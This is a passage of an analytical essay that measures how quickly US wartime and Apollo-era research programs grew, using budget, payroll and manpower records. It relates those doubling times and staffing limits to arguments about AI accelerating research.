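# How fast can research be scaled up? The evidence from wartime science, the Manhattan Project and Apollo

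## The four programs and the question they are used to answer

A crash program is a research and development effort in which a state accepts high cost and waste to get a result sooner. Between 1940 and 1969 the United States ran four famous ones. The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) directed most civilian research for the Second World War. The radar program, which OSRD funded, let Allied ships and aircraft find an enemy in the dark. The Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb, and Apollo put astronauts on the Moon. Policy writers usually study these programs to learn how a government should organise science. They also help answer a narrower question: how fast can research grow when a funder will pay almost anything to speed it up?

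The question has a practical use now that AI systems do part of the work of research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that human research effort grows slowly, while that of AI systems grows much faster because developers keep adding computing power and getting more work out of each unit of it. Once AI effort is about as large as human effort, the total should start to grow at something like the AI rate, and the paper concludes that a century of technological progress could then fit into less than ten years. It illustrates this pace by replaying the twentieth century at ten times its real speed, so that the Manhattan Project takes about three months from its launch to Hiroshima.

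No country has ever expanded research at such a pace. The crash programs are the best-documented attempts by a state to expand research quickly, so they are a natural place to look for the obstacles.

The White House has linked its Genesis Mission, an Energy Department effort to speed up research with AI, to the Manhattan Project. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that federal agencies have committed over $5 billion to the mission across 278 projects. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The historian Adam Tooze, in Caixin's *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* (2026) ("No, the AI race is not today's Manhattan Project"), objects that the comparison gives a sanitised picture, since the present danger came from private companies and the commercial logic of search engines and advertising. These objections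 are mostly about politics and risk, but Tooze's also matters for speed, because a wartime government could give a project first call on scarce materials, while a company has to buy them.

In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat (2022) object instead that people who want a wartime model nearly always choose the Manhattan Project, although the bomb was one of dozens of problems that OSRD took on.

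### The programs

OSRD began as a one-page proposal. In June 1940, as France fell to Germany, the engineer Vannevar Bush asked President Roosevelt for a committee of scientists to direct weapons research. Roosevelt agreed in less than ten minutes, according to the official history by Gosling (2010), *The Manhattan Project*. The National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) started with eight members and no other staff. On 28 June 1941 Roosevelt placed it inside a larger agency, OSRD, with Bush as director, money from Congress, a medical branch and the authority to develop devices as well as study them. Universities and firms did the research under more than 2,500 OSRD contracts worth about $536 million. Gross and Sampat count more than 10,000 technical reports and about 2,500 scientific articles by the contractors, whose work also led to almost 8,000 inventions and some 3,000 patents. The results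 included the proximity fuze, which uses radar to explode a shell near its target, and the malaria drug chloroquine. The government disbanded the agency in 1947. Bush's 1945 report to the president argued for federal support of science in peacetime, and *A New Endless Frontier* (2026), by the US policy group SCSP, revisits it to consider what a version for the age of AI would look like.

Radar detects distant objects by sending out radio waves and picking up the reflections. Physicists understood the principle before the war, but nobody in the United States had a strong enough source of microwaves, the short radio waves that give a sharp picture from a small antenna. In September 1940 a British mission under Henry Tizard brought over such a source, the cavity magnetron. Within weeks NDRC had set up the Radiation Laboratory, or Rad Lab, at MIT under the nuclear physicist Lee DuBridge. The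 name was meant to mislead outsiders. DuBridge's *History and Activities of the Radiation Laboratory* (1946) describes it as NDRC's largest single enterprise. At its peak it employed between 3,500 and 4,000 people, depending on the source. Its staff developed more than 100 radar systems and, according to MIT News' *RadLab evolves into modern RLE*, designed almost half the radar that the Allies and others deployed in the war. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which descends from the Rad Lab and has some interest in its reputation, credits airborne radar with turning the fight against German submarines. The submarines sank 117 Allied ships in November 1942, but only nine in September and October 1943 together. Other things also changed in the Atlantic that year, though few historians would leave radar out of the explanation. The Rad Lab closed on 31 December 1945.

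The United States ran the Manhattan Project to build an atomic bomb before Germany did. Such a bomb needs a material whose atoms can split in a chain reaction. The two suitable materials were uranium-235, which makes up less than one percent of natural uranium, and plutonium, which engineers have to produce in a reactor. The Army Corps of Engineers established the Manhattan Engineer District on 13 August 1942, and Leslie Groves, an Army engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, took command in September. His organisation built uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington state and a bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico. The first test took place on 16 July 1945, and in August the United States dropped two bombs on Japan. The project cost about $2.2 billion. It turned out that German scientists had made little progress toward a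 weapon during the war.

On 12 April 1961 the Soviet Union embarrassed the United States by putting the first human, Yuri Gagarin, in space. Six weeks later President Kennedy responded by asking Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon before the decade was out. According to NASA's *The Decision to Go to the Moon*, Kennedy wanted a contest the United States had a strong chance of winning, and he chose a Moon landing because he concluded, after consulting his advisers, that the country had a potential lead there. NASA, the civilian space agency, ran the Apollo program under administrator James Webb. The program employed 400,000 Americans at one time, according to NASA's *60 Years Ago*. Neil Armstrong stepped onto the Moon on 20 July 1969, and the last landing followed in December 1972. Stine (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology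 R&D Programs*, puts the cost at $19.4 billion for fiscal years 1960 to 1973 and notes that NASA has also published a figure of $25.4 billion, probably because analysts disagree about which activities belong to Apollo.

How much of Apollo was research is open to dispute. John Logsdon argues in *John F. Kennedy's Space Legacy and Its Lessons for Today* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2011) that the landing needed no major technological innovation, only a very expensive use of what engineers already knew in 1961. But Kennedy's request included rocket boosters much larger than any then under development. If Logsdon is right, Apollo is good evidence of how fast a country can expand engineering but weak evidence of how fast it can make discoveries.

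### Where one program ends and the next begins

The four programs overlap, so treating them as separate data points counts some things twice. The radar work belonged to OSRD from the start. The atomic bomb work began slightly before OSRD, with a Committee on Uranium that Roosevelt appointed in October 1939. According to the Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium*, the first federal money was a $6,000 grant to Columbia University in February 1940. NDRC absorbed the committee that June, and OSRD took it over a year later.

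The Army took over the project in stages. In June 1942 Bush and the War Department divided the work. OSRD kept the university research and the pilot-plant studies, and the Army took over engineering design, procurement and the choice of sites. By December 1942 the project had advanced far enough for the Army to take all of it, and Army contracts replaced the OSRD ones. The Department of Energy's *Office of Scientific Research and Development* states that OSRD's role had ended "for all practical purposes" by 1 May 1943, the date Gross and Sampat give for the transfer. Bush and his deputy James Conant, the president of Harvard, stayed on as advisers.

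Funding was far larger after that date than before it. Gross and Sampat value OSRD's fission contracts at $19 million. The Department of Energy counts appropriations, and gives $14.6 million under OSRD and $0.5 million under NDRC, against $2.2 billion under the Army. Yet much of the basic science was done before that date, including the first controlled chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's group achieved in Chicago on 2 December 1942. The Manhattan Project's apparent speed therefore depends on the starting date. The first test came just under three years after the creation of the Manhattan District, but almost six years after the first meeting of the Committee on Uranium. Gosling sees no single decision that created the project, so a researcher who wants to time it has to choose a starting date and justify it.

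### Three programs in wartime and one in peace

OSRD and the Rad Lab opened before the United States entered the war in December 1941, but they did most of their work during it, and the war changed what a program could ask of people. The military was drafting more than ten million men. Conant later wrote that "human beings outdo themselves when their friends and relatives are facing battle." Secrecy also helped. Groves could make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics, and in February 1944 congressional leaders in effect let the War Department spend whatever it needed on a project they knew almost nothing about.

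Kennedy had a rival but no war. Stine treats the rivalry as a similar force, since in both periods a perceived threat brought political support and a single clear goal. Support for Apollo was still weaker. Former president Eisenhower called the Moon race "nuts", and in 1963 Congress cut NASA's budget and Kennedy ordered three reviews of the commitment, the last of which considered cancelling it. Apollo is more useful as evidence than its share of research would suggest, because it is the only case here with money and a deadline but no war, although a single case is not enough to determine how much difference the war made.

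### Inputs, output and capacity

"Research grew" can mean that research inputs, output or capacity grew. Research inputs are people, money, equipment, materials and, for AI, compute, which is the computing power that developers use to train, run and experiment on AI systems. Research output is what research produces, such as working devices, methods, findings and patents. Research capacity is how much research a country or organisation can do in a given time with the people and facilities it has.

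Penicillin shows that research inputs can rise without a matching rise in output or national capacity. In 1941 doctors knew that the drug worked against bacteria but had far too little of it. OSRD's medical committee backed two routes to a larger supply. Chemists at nine firms, two universities and the Department of Agriculture tried to work out the structure of the molecule and synthesize it, while other teams tried to grow the natural mould in bulk. The Allied armies' penicillin came from the mould. The chemists, some of whom had promised results in months, had made no usable synthetic penicillin by the time the committee shut their program down. Inputs to synthesis had risen a great deal and wartime output was close to nothing, though the knowledge helped later chemists develop semi-synthetic penicillins in the 1950s. National capacity had presumably not risen either, since the firms already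 employed most of these chemists. The inputs are also hard to see in the accounts, because several firms had begun work on synthesis by themselves and the committee signed token contracts with them that carried no money.

Spending can also overstate the amount of research. Most of the Manhattan Project's $2.2 billion went to factories and the towns around them, so changes in its budget mainly reflect construction.

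The argument about AI has the same gap between input and output. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* measures AI research effort, an input, by the number of human researchers who would be needed to make an equal contribution. A century of progress in a decade is an output, so predicting it from research effort requires a further argument about how much progress extra effort produces. The paper predicts a smaller speed-up in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments.

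The growth figures also need to be read with reallocation in mind, which means moving trained people from one field or job to another rather than training new ones. The Rad Lab is an almost pure example. MIT happened to be hosting a conference on applied nuclear physics in the autumn of 1940, and by its end the new laboratory's organisers had recruited their core staff from the attendees. Radar gained a research staff within days, but the country had no more physicists than before, and nuclear physics had fewer. OSRD also reallocated industrial researchers when it asked companies to take their best men off company problems. Kennedy told Congress that Apollo might mean the "diversion" of scientists and engineers from work where they were "already thinly spread".

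Reallocating researchers from neighbouring fields can make one field grow very quickly, until those fields have no one left to move. Such growth is weak evidence of how fast research as a whole can grow. Reallocation also has no close counterpart for AI systems, since a developer with enough compute can run more copies of a model without taking researchers away from other work.

### What a bound would mean

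If a historian finds that the research staff in some field doubled within a certain number of months, that supports a lower bound on how fast research can be scaled up under similar conditions. A rich country with many trained scientists and a war to fight can expand its research staff at least that fast. A company might not match that rate without a pool of idle or movable talent, and AI developers might not match it without enough chips.

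An upper bound, a rate that research cannot exceed, is much harder to establish. The programs would have to have moved as fast as possible, and whatever held them back would have to hold back AI-driven research too. There is reason to doubt the first condition, because NDRC's own leaders disagreed about whether fission deserved the money, and the uranium work received only small sums in its first two years. The second condition depends on what the obstacle was. A shortage of trained physicists limits research that depends on physicists, but a six-month test would delay AI-driven research too. So even if the history doesn't set a limit on how fast research inputs can grow, it could still be evidence about how fast results can arrive.

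Stine compares the Manhattan Project and Apollo with the federal energy research that followed the oil shocks of the 1970s. The energy research cost more in total than either program, $118 billion in 2008 dollars over 35 years, but most observers regard it as less successful. Leaving out less successful programs hardly matters when measuring growth in inputs, but anyone who estimates the return on a crash program from the famous successes alone will overestimate it.

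### The kinds of evidence

Budget and payroll records give the most reliable numbers because clerks compiled them at the time for their own purposes. They show how fast inputs grew but don't directly measure output. Manpower records, which are surveys and registers of people's training and workplaces, make it possible to distinguish moving trained people into a program from training new ones.

Program histories follow a single device from the laboratory to its use, which is the best way to find the points where a large staff had to wait for something that more people could not speed up. Many of these histories rely on the memories of the people in charge. Gross and Sampat advise reading such accounts with caution, because their writers may have had policy agendas.

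The closest thing to a test of how much time a crash effort saved is a comparison between countries. Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union all worked on fission with different resources and different urgency, and the first Soviet test came in 1949. But the countries differed in much besides effort, especially in how the war affected them. Economic studies can estimate the cost of speed. They are strongest on after-effects, because economists can compare places and fields that received many OSRD contracts with those that received few. Figures on today's AI laboratories cover staff, spending and compute during an expansion that is still under way.

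## Budget and payroll records: how fast the programs grew

Doubling time is the time a growing quantity takes to double, and it makes programs of very different sizes comparable. If a quantity grows steadily from N₀ to N₁ in t months, its doubling time T is

T = t × ln 2 / ln(N₁/N₀)

where ln is the natural logarithm. OSRD is a convenient example. Gross and Sampat put its budget at $6.2 million in the fiscal year 1940–41, $39.6 million in 1941–42 and $142.5 million in 1942–43. The earliest and latest of these years lie 24 months apart. Dividing 142.5 by 6.2 gives 23.0, whose natural logarithm is 3.13, and ln 2 is 0.693, so T = 24 × 0.693 / 3.13 = 5.3 months. As a check, 24 months contain about four and a half periods of 5.3 months, and doubling something four and a half times multiplies it by roughly 23.

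The programs all grew quickly at first and more slowly later. A single doubling time averages the two phases, so the table splits some series into parts. It also gives scientists and engineers their own rows for the Rad Lab and NASA's human spaceflight center, where the staff records list them separately.

| Series | Start | End | Months | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSRD budget, early years | $6.2m (1940–41) | $142.5m (1942–43) | 24 | 5.3 |
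| OSRD budget, later years | $142.5m (1942–43) | $167.5m (1944–45) | 24 | 103 |
| Rad Lab, all staff | 30 (Dec 1940) | 3,897 (Aug 1945) | 56 | 8.0 |
| Rad Lab, scientists and engineers | 30 (Dec 1940) | 1,189 (Aug 1945) | 56 | 10.5 |
| Rad Lab, all staff, first two years | 30 (Dec 1940) | over 1,000 (Dec 1942) | 24 | under 5 |
| Rad Lab, all staff, later years | over 1,000 (Dec 1942) | 3,897 (Aug 1945) | 32 | 16 or more |
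| Proximity fuze group, all staff | under 100 (Apr 1942) | over 700 (by Apr 1944) | 24 | 8.5 or less |
| Manhattan Project, monthly spending | $2.0m (Jan 1943) | $69.0m (Jan 1944) | 12 | 2.4 |
| Manhattan Project, contractor employees | near zero (Aug 1942) | 125,310 (June 1944) | 22 | no meaningful figure |
| NASA budget | $500m (1960) | $5.2bn (1965) | 60 | 18 |
| NASA contractor staff | 36,500 (1960) | 376,700 (1965) | 60 | 18 |
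| NASA civil servants | 10,000 (1960) | 36,000 (1966) | 72 | 39 |
| NASA human spaceflight center, all staff | 45 (Oct 1958) | 3,345 (June 1963) | 56 | 9.0 |
| NASA human spaceflight center, scientists and engineers | 35 (Oct 1958) | 1,514 (June 1963) | 56 | 10.3 |
| The same, after Kennedy's Moon speech | 354 (June 1961) | 1,514 (June 1963) | 24 | 11.5 |

The dollar amounts are not adjusted for inflation. Prices rose during the war, so OSRD's real budget grew a little more slowly than these figures suggest.

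### OSRD: two years of growth and a plateau

OSRD's budget grew at a rate that doubled it about every four and a half months between its first and second fiscal years, and every six and a half months between the second and third. Growth then nearly stopped. The agency received $162.5 million in 1943–44 and $167.5 million in 1944–45, and at that rate the budget would have taken more than twenty years to double. In 1945–46 it received $17.9 million and wound down.

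The handover of the atomic work to the Army explains little of the plateau, because OSRD spent only about $18 million on atomic energy in all. Congress cut its appropriation from $129.6 million for 1943–44 to $98.6 million for 1944–45, and OSRD's total funding rose only because the Army and Navy more than doubled their transfers to the agency. Money had also run short during the years of fast growth. When the appropriation for 1942–43 fell short, OSRD got $6 million from the War and Navy Departments to avoid cutting back radar, and MIT covered $500,000 of the Rad Lab's payroll until the funds arrived.

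OSRD's budget is a better measure of research than the Manhattan Project's, because the agency paid for research and development and built little. It still exaggerates the early growth somewhat. From 1942 the agency paid universities an extra 50 percent of the salaries on each contract, and firms an extra 100 percent, to cover overhead such as buildings and administration. By November 1945 its auditors had found that it had overpaid about half of its large contractors, mainly because the standard formula gave too much to fast-growing operations. OSRD recovered the excess or reduced later payments. MIT had noticed earlier that overhead at the Rad Lab grew more slowly than the budget, and it voluntarily lowered its rate from 50 percent to 30 percent in 1942 and to 10 percent by 1944.

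OSRD's own payroll, by contrast, greatly understates wartime research, because contractors did nearly all of it. Gross and Sampat give the agency's peak as 850 full-time employees and 1,500 people in all, while the contractors' laboratories engaged tens of thousands of scientists.

### The Rad Lab: physicists at the start, a mixed payroll at the end

The American Institute of Physics catalog entry *MIT Radiation Laboratory records, 1941-1991* gives the growth figures that histories of the laboratory usually quote, from 30 physicists in December 1940 to almost 3,900 people by late 1945. Staff therefore doubled every eight months on average, or every seven and a half months if the count starts with the 20 or so scientists who were there in November 1940.

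Both figures compare physicists with a payroll that included draftsmen, mechanics and secretaries. Of the 3,897 employees in August 1945, 1,189 were scientists and engineers. The other 2,708 (1,301 men and 1,407 women) had supporting jobs. If only scientists and engineers are counted at both dates, the doubling time rises to about ten months. Some of these scientists were no longer doing research in the ordinary sense, because after Pearl Harbor the laboratory also took on engineering design, small production runs, installation, training and field repairs.

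Growth also slowed sharply, which the average doesn't show. In early 1942 DuBridge estimated that the laboratory would need 3,000 people to do all these jobs, six times its staff at the time, so it must have had about 500. Staff had therefore doubled every three or four months during its first year or so. The laboratory passed 1,000 employees by the end of 1942, and after that it took at least 16 months to double. It still had work to do, but the draft was taking young men, and the staff kept outgrowing their buildings. By early 1942 they were already spread over five locations, and MIT didn't finish its largest wartime addition for them until early 1944.

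Johns Hopkins University's proximity fuze group grew at a similar rate. It had fewer than 100 staff in April 1942 and more than 700 within two years, a doubling time of eight and a half months at most. That count doesn't separate scientists from the people who coordinated production at more than 300 companies.

### The Manhattan Project: fast growth, mostly in construction

The best-known employment figure for any of the programs is the Manhattan Project's 125,310. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, takes it from the Army's once-secret report on the project's personnel in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013). He writes that in late 1942 the project still existed mostly in discussions and on paper. Employment peaked in June 1944, 22 months after the Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District.

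Any doubling time calculated from this growth depends almost entirely on the starting number, and a small starting number can make almost any program seem to grow very fast. If the project had 1,000 workers in August 1942, employment doubled every 3.2 months. If it had 100, employment doubled every 2.1 months, and if it had 10,000, every 6 months.

The Manhattan Project's monthly spending is a real example of the same problem, that the growth rate depends on the starting month. In a comment under Wellerstein's post, Stan Norris reproduces the figures from *The New World*, Hewlett and Anderson's history of the project. Spending was $2.0 million in January 1943, $25.1 million in July and $68.0 million in November. It was only slightly higher in January 1944, at $69.0 million, so nearly all of the year's growth came in the first ten months. Over the full year spending doubled every 2.4 months,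 by far the fastest rate in the table. But the Army's accounts begin with $15 million in August 1942, which it transferred to OSRD, and then drop to $24,000 in September. Spending peaked at $111.4 million in August 1944. Its doubling time up to that peak is 8.3 months if measured from August 1942 and 1.9 months if measured from September 1942. The programs' early growth rates therefore deserve suspicion, and any argument that rests on one of them should state its starting date.

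Most of these workers were building or running plants. On the Army's chart of monthly employment, construction at Oak Ridge and Hanford took about a year to reach its maximum, and total construction employment peaked in early 1944. After that the main job was running the plants, and Oak Ridge needed far more operators than Hanford. The category that includes Los Alamos is barely visible on the chart. Wellerstein puts it at a couple of thousand people at most, less than two percent of the project's peak. Other scientists worked on the bomb in Chicago, Berkeley and elsewhere, so the true share of researchers was higher, though it must still have been small. The chart is good evidence of how fast a government can build factories, but it shows very little about how fast the bomb's research staff grew.

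It also leaves out how many people had to be hired to reach the peak. The project's contractors made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946, and more than 560,000 people left. Turnover among construction workers averaged 20 percent a month at Hanford and 17 percent at Oak Ridge, compared with 6.6 percent among the people who ran the Oak Ridge plants. At 20 percent a month, a worker stays about five months on average. Wellerstein finds that a replacement rate of about 17 percent a month across the whole project roughly reproduces the total number of hires. At that rate, keeping 125,000 jobs filled took some 21,000 new people every month. He estimates that about 485,000 people were hired during the war alone, though this may count some people twice because they were rehired.

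At Hanford, three construction workers resigned for every one the contractors dismissed. The most common reason for resigning was illness, at 26 percent. Another 19 percent were moving elsewhere, 14 percent had found a different job, and only 2 percent complained about wages. About a quarter of those dismissed had done unsatisfactory work, and the rest were chronically absent. Each replacement also needed a security check, and the project rejected a great many applicants for Hanford and Oak Ridge.

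Turnover was much lower at the Rad Lab. It employed 6,215 people over its whole life and 3,897 at its peak, or 1.6 people per peak job, compared with nearly four for the Manhattan Project. If research staff had left as often as Hanford's carpenters, the Rad Lab would have spent much of the war training new staff. Low turnover presumably mattered a good deal to how much research the staff could do, though it is easy to overlook in records of growth.

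### NASA: ten times the contractors in five years

NASA grew more slowly than the wartime programs. *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*, a history of how the agency found money and people for the Moon landing, reports that contractor staff rose from 36,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965, and the annual budget from $500 million to $5.2 billion. Each doubled about every 18 months. The history describes the contractors as working on Apollo, but Kennedy didn't propose the landing until 1961, so the 1960 figure presumably covers NASA's contractors in general.

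NASA's larger base accounts for much of the difference. Its contractor staff grew from 36,500 to 376,700 in five years, a net gain of 340,000 people, or about 5,700 a month. The Manhattan Project went from almost nobody to 125,310 in 22 months, which is also about 5,700 a month. NASA kept up that rate for nearly three times as long, when the country was larger and without a war, though the Manhattan Project also had to replace an enormous number of people who left.

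NASA's own payroll grew much more slowly, from 10,000 civil servants in 1960 to 36,000 in 1966. Contractors did most of the work. Van Nimmen, Bruno and Rosholt (1976) report in *NASA Historical Data Book, 1958-1968* that by fiscal year 1962, 90 percent of the agency's spending went to contractors. They compare NASA with its predecessor, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), which did most of its research in its own laboratories. In 1958 NACA had about 8,000 employees and a budget of about $100 million. By 1967 NASA was spending more than $5 billion a year, fifty times as much, with about four and a half times the staff.

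Some of NASA's early growth also came from taking over existing groups. The agency opened in October 1958 with NACA's employees. It acquired the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology ran for the Army, that December, and the Army's rocket team under Wernher von Braun about a year later. These people were already doing much the same work, so acquiring them didn't expand the national research effort. The data are least complete for this period. Van Nimmen and colleagues warn of gaps and inconsistencies between 1958 and 1961, when a staff struggling with rapid change kept only essential records. Crash programs generally have this problem, because staff have the least time for record-keeping when growth is fastest.

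### What Kennedy's decision did to hiring

One NASA staffing series is unusually informative because it counts scientists and engineers separately, gives figures for every half-year and spans a political decision with a known date. The series covers the Space Task Group, the small team that NASA formed in 1958 to put an American in space. The team became the Manned Spacecraft Center near Houston, which developed the Apollo spacecraft. *Personnel Growth*, an appendix of NASA staff statistics, lists 35 scientists and engineers in October 1958 and 1,514 in June 1963, an average doubling time of 10.3 months.

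Growth was slow before Kennedy's speech of 25 May 1961. The group went from 266 scientists and engineers in December 1959 to 354 in June 1961, and at that rate it would have taken more than three and a half years to double. Over the next two years the number more than quadrupled, doubling every 11.5 months. It rose by about a third in the second half of 1961, and growth was fastest in the first half of 1962, when the number went from 470 to 799. This is the clearest evidence in these records of how much a political decision can speed up a research organisation's hiring, but it is a rough measure and comes from a single, favoured organisation.

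The average over the whole series is close to the Rad Lab's 10.5 months for scientists and engineers. Both organisations began with about 30 people and had between 1,100 and 1,600 scientists and engineers 56 months later. Some of this agreement must be luck, but it makes it harder to argue that only a war could produce such growth. At larger sizes the peacetime center grew faster, going from 1,152 employees to 3,345 in 18 months, while the Rad Lab took 32 months to go from over 1,000 to 3,897. The Rad Lab had to compete with the draft and every other war project for the same people, so although the war created the laboratory, it may have slowed its later growth.

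The jobs differed somewhat, however. NASA wanted its centers to have enough expertise to plan projects, write specifications and supervise contractors, so many of the engineers in Houston were checking other people's work.

The appendix also counts the staff on Mercury, NASA's first human spaceflight program. In mid-1961, about 770 of the group's 794 people worked on Mercury. Two years later, about 400 of 3,345 did. Staff on everything else, mainly the later Gemini and Apollo programs, rose from about two dozen to more than 2,900, doubling every three and a half months, while the center's total staff doubled in nearly twelve. Mercury's staff fell by about half from its peak in January 1962, so some of the people on the new work probably came from the old. Figures for Apollo alone would therefore have shown growth about three times as fast as the organisation's.

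### Peak shares of the national economy

Spending as a share of GDP, the total value of what a country produces in a year, shows how much of the country's resources its government was willing to commit. Two sources agree on the Manhattan Project but seem to disagree on Apollo. Levin and Maas's *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), a paper on when a state might start a crash program for advanced AI, puts both programs at about 0.4 percent of GDP at their peak. Berg and Ho's *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (2025), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, gives 0.4 percent for the Manhattan Project and about 0.8 percent for the Apollo years.

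The higher figure, 0.8 percent, covers all of NASA and is the right one for the whole American civilian space effort. Van Nimmen and colleagues state that the Moon landing was never more than 60 percent of the agency's effort, and 60 percent of 0.8 is just under 0.5. *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* estimates that about half of NASA's budget went to human spaceflight, most of it to Apollo, which gives 0.4 percent or slightly less. The two estimates are therefore compatible, and 0.4 to 0.5 percent is the better number for Apollo itself.

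The monthly accounts confirm the Manhattan Project's share of GDP. The Army spent $939 million on the project in 1944, or 0.4 percent of an American GDP of roughly $220 billion. Spending in August 1944 ran at an annual rate of 0.6 percent of GDP, so the peak share also depends on whether it is measured over a year or a month. The project's share of the labor force was smaller, about 0.2 percent at its peak by Wellerstein's estimate, as one would expect of a project that bought so much equipment and material.

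Few research projects come near these shares. Levin and Maas calculate that 0.4 percent of American GDP in 2020 was about $80 billion. The International Space Station cost $11 to $15 billion a year over ten years, and the Human Genome Project the equivalent of about $400 million a year.

OSRD is nearer the bottom of this scale than its reputation suggests. In 1944–45, its best-funded year, it received about 0.07 percent of GDP. In calendar year 1944 the Army spent almost six times as much on the bomb as OSRD received for everything else in 1943–44, from radar to malaria. A shortage of scientists explains the plateau after 1943 better than a national shortage of money does. The country could clearly have paid for a larger OSRD, but by 1944 OSRD's contractors could take on a new problem only by dropping an old one.

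## Manpower records: where the trained people came from

Signs of the shortage of scientists that held OSRD back by 1944 had appeared before the United States entered the war. By October 1941 OSRD research had involved 78 percent of the country's top physicists and 52 percent of its top chemists. Gross and Sampat take these figures from Irvin Stewart, the agency's executive secretary, who identified the top scientists from the directory *American Men of Science*. NDRC had first met only fifteen months earlier, which was too little time to train new physicists, so the programs had grown by moving existing scientists from other work.

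Growth by reallocation has an arithmetic limit. If a program already uses a share s of a pool whose size is fixed, it can grow by a factor of at most 1/s, and the number of doublings left is

n = log₂(1/s)

For the top physicists, 1/0.78 is 1.28, so n = 0.36, or about a third of a doubling. For the top chemists, n = 0.94, or almost one doubling. OSRD's budget was doubling every 5.3 months in these years. If its use of scientists had grown as fast, it would have run out of top physicists in about eight weeks and of top chemists in five months.

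According to Time's *Science Hush-Hushed* (1942), the share of physicists working on military problems rose from one in four in the spring of 1941 to nearly three in four a year later.

| Group | Share on war work | Largest possible growth | Doublings left |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physicists, spring 1941 | about 25% | 4.0 times | 2.0 |
| Top physicists, October 1941 | 78% | 1.28 times | 0.36 |
| Top chemists, October 1941 | 52% | 1.92 times | 0.94 |
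| All physicists, May 1942 | nearly 75% | 1.33 times | 0.42 |

Tripling in a year means doubling about every seven and a half months, and new graduates can't have contributed much to that growth. *Scientists Against Time* (Baxter, 1968), the official history of OSRD, gives a 1941 estimate of 6,800 physicists in the country, which would mean that about 3,400 of them moved to military work that year. Henry Barton, the director of the American Institute of Physics, told *Time* that universities were turning out no more than 500 a year, while the need was growing by 1,500 to 2,000. Even if every graduate had gone straight into a war laboratory, they would have made up only about one in seven of the newcomers. At 500 graduates a year, the profession would have taken almost fourteen years to double, even if nobody had retired.

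The figure of 6,800 is uncertain because people rated their own abilities, and Baxter thinks the estimates for the various sciences included thousands who were unfit for research. Delo (1948), in *Scientists in Uniform, World War II*, a report on an Army survey, states that nobody had ever accurately determined the number of American scientists. But even if only half of the 6,800 could do research, the graduates could have made up at most about three in ten of the newcomers.

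OSRD's budget kept growing after the agency ran short of eminent physicists. It grew 3.6-fold between 1941–42 and 1942–43, far more than the 1.28-fold growth that Stewart's count would allow. Some of the scientists he counted may have been working for OSRD only a day or two a week, and could have increased their hours. Contractors could also hire less eminent researchers and many more support staff. The 78 percent figure therefore constrains the number of top physicists much more tightly than it constrains total research inputs.

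### Taking the work to the scientists

In the summer of 1940, Conant and Frank Jewett, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, surveyed the staff and laboratories of the leading universities, which was one of NDRC's first steps. NDRC used their list so heavily that people called it "the Bible". When it placed contracts, NDRC preferred institutions that needed the fewest new people and the least new equipment. Its leaders knew that concentrating the money in a few places would draw criticism, but scientists who stayed where they were did not have to spend time moving or building a laboratory. OSRD's overhead payments also made it easier for universities and firms to release their researchers to work on war problems.

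The government also spent $1.5 million on a National Roster of scientific personnel, which registered 690,000 people. According to Baxter, its punch cards were useful for finding out things like which American scientists spoke Italian, but OSRD's recruiters already knew the outstanding physicists and chemists, and found promising younger ones through them. The Roster was more useful for filling the lower ranks.

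Some institutions changed fields almost completely while their staff stayed in the same jobs. According to NIST's *World War II Research (1941-45)*, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory, reported in February 1940 that it was conducting "very few projects" for the War Department. By December 1941, 90 percent of its staff were on war research. General Electric's laboratories had converted entirely to war work by the spring of 1942, according to Time, and scientists at the University of Chicago had shelved 90 percent of their peacetime projects.

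Other research slowed as trained people moved to war work. The American Physical Society heard 50 papers at its spring meeting in 1942 instead of the usual 150 or more, and some technical journals had shrunk by half. Part of the drop was due to secrecy, because physicists were doing work they couldn't publish. But the giant telescope at Mount Palomar had to wait until after the war because its technicians had moved to military work.

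### Keeping scientists out of the Army

The military was drafting men of the same age as many of the best radar researchers. Conant tried to have the 1940 draft law exempt physicists, chemists, doctors and dentists, along with students of those subjects, but the military insisted on dropping the clause. Instead, some 6,800 local draft boards, about one for every physicist in the country, decided whom to defer. OSRD set up an office to argue for deferments, and by the end of 1942 the boards had deferred all but 16 of the 3,602 people whose requests it endorsed. Over the whole war, OSRD and its contractors asked for 9,766 deferments and lost 64 people to the draft.

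Baxter gives good reasons to think the draft did more harm than a loss of less than one percent suggests. The count of 64 leaves out many able young men for whom OSRD and its contractors didn't request deferments because the chances seemed hopeless, and others they avoided hiring for the same reason. It also leaves out the hundreds, perhaps thousands, of scientists they needed who chose to enlist.

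Bush had proposed a reserved list of research workers whom the draft boards should leave alone, and it mostly held until February 1944, when Roosevelt ordered a review of every deferment for men under 26. The Rad Lab then had 925 men with staff ratings, 290 of them under 26. Karl Compton, the president of MIT, wrote that 17 of the 19 researchers on one high-priority project were that young and that probably fewer than a dozen other people in the world could do the job. The state draft director still intended to refuse deferment to at least fifty of the laboratory's radar experts. Bush saved the list in mid-May with the War Department's help, but it took weeks of his and other senior people's time. He complained that the services were asking him for large new programs while the government left him no hope of hiring anyone to carry them out. OSRD's budget had also stopped growing by then.

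By 1945 the deferment system mainly determined who would bear the shortage. When the government reviewed men aged 26 to 29 that January, it let OSRD keep all of its people, while industry was to lose 70 percent of its scientists in that age group. Bush worried that industry would then be unable to produce in time the equipment that OSRD had developed.

### Younger staff, soldiers and higher pay

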